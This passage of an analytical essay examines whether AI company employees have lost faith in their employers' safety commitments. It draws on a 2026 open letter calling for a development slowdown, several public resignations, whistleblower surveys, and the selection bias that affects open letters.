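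Most of the companies that responded to the employees' letter were receptive. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work. Anthropic supported the letter and was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment. Google told Metz and Ghaffary only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely (*More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*).

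Company leaders were involved in the letter too. Amodei and Kaplan signed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter also contains the argument Anthropic used to justify dropping its pledge, that no company can safely slow down alone. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz replied that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter.

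Some signatories went further in their public comments. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wrote that the risks were too serious "to be left to voluntary industry commitments alone" and asked for binding regulation. Hers seems to be the only one of the 70 comments that mentions voluntary commitments. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI quoted the company's position that decisions about the pace of progress should be democratic, then said the public would need more information about training and internal use of models. Human rights campaigners similarly quote a government's principles back at it, although Wolfe was agreeing with his employer.

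The letter is therefore good evidence that many staff wanted governments to be able to impose a slowdown, but it gives little reason to think that a gap between developers' words and conduct had disillusioned them. If a company that endorsed the letter later lobbies against a law to pace development, critics could quote the endorsement.

### People who left

A few employees have resigned and publicly described something like a gap between their company's words and its conduct. When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Kokotajlo had left the month before, after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI.

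Neither Leike nor Kokotajlo gave up on AI safety. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and signed "Pacing the Frontier" two years later. Kokotajlo was one of 13 current and former employees behind an open letter in June 2024. As The Hill reported, they argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable. They asked the companies to stop banning criticism over safety and to support a culture of speaking openly. Kokotajlo also campaigned for disclosure laws. After the 2026 letter, he raised his estimate of the chance that the world would slow AI development, which suggests he had not settled into cynicism.

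Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February 2026, two weeks before the company dropped its pledge. In a farewell letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation, but he named no broken commitment. He said he might study poetry and wanted to become invisible for a while. His departure looks like withdrawal, though he didn't express contempt for the company.

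Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, had signed the letter in July. According to The Straits Times, he feared that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity. He reportedly left because of this danger, which would worry him even at a company that kept every promise. Hubinger gave a similar warning, putting the chance of such an outcome within ten years above 10%, but stayed at Anthropic.

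### What the rest of the staff think

Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of AI employees' views on their employers' safety commitments. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who want to raise concerns, has run an anonymous survey open to staff at six developers and promised a report. The respondents are volunteers and the initiative plans not to compare companies, so the results may not show whether staff trust one developer's promises more than another's.

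The group has also interviewed current and former insiders. In *Publish your whistleblowing policies*, part of its campaign, it says many do not know, understand or trust their company's system for reporting concerns. One found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedure. The group gives no sample size and has an interest in showing that whistleblowers need help. AIWI also told Transformer, for *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that an AI company it did not name had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign aimed at the company's staff.

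AIWI also reviewed known whistleblower cases in AI and technology, and found that in most of them the person first raised the concern inside the company and went outside only after that failed. This fits the economist Albert Hirschman's argument in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people attached to an organisation tend to complain before they leave. But the review could include only people who eventually went outside the company, so it would miss an engineer who mentioned a problem to her manager, got nowhere and let it drop.

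Open letters and public resignations have the same bias. Signing a letter or publishing a reason for leaving can annoy an employer and put off the next one, so it makes sense mainly for people who think somebody might listen. Even with their bosses' approval, almost a quarter of those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" at launch did so anonymously. Employees who have given up can avoid these risks by leaving quietly or staying for the salary.

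Suppose that 1,000 employees believe their company has broken its word, and half of them still expect it to improve. If 10% of the hopeful half and 1% of the others sign a protest letter, it will have 50 hopeful signatories and five who have lost hope. Someone judging by the letter would conclude that about nine in ten disappointed employees still expected the company to improve, when only half did. Anonymous surveys that follow the same people over several years, including after they leave, could correct for this if enough of those who had lost hope responded.
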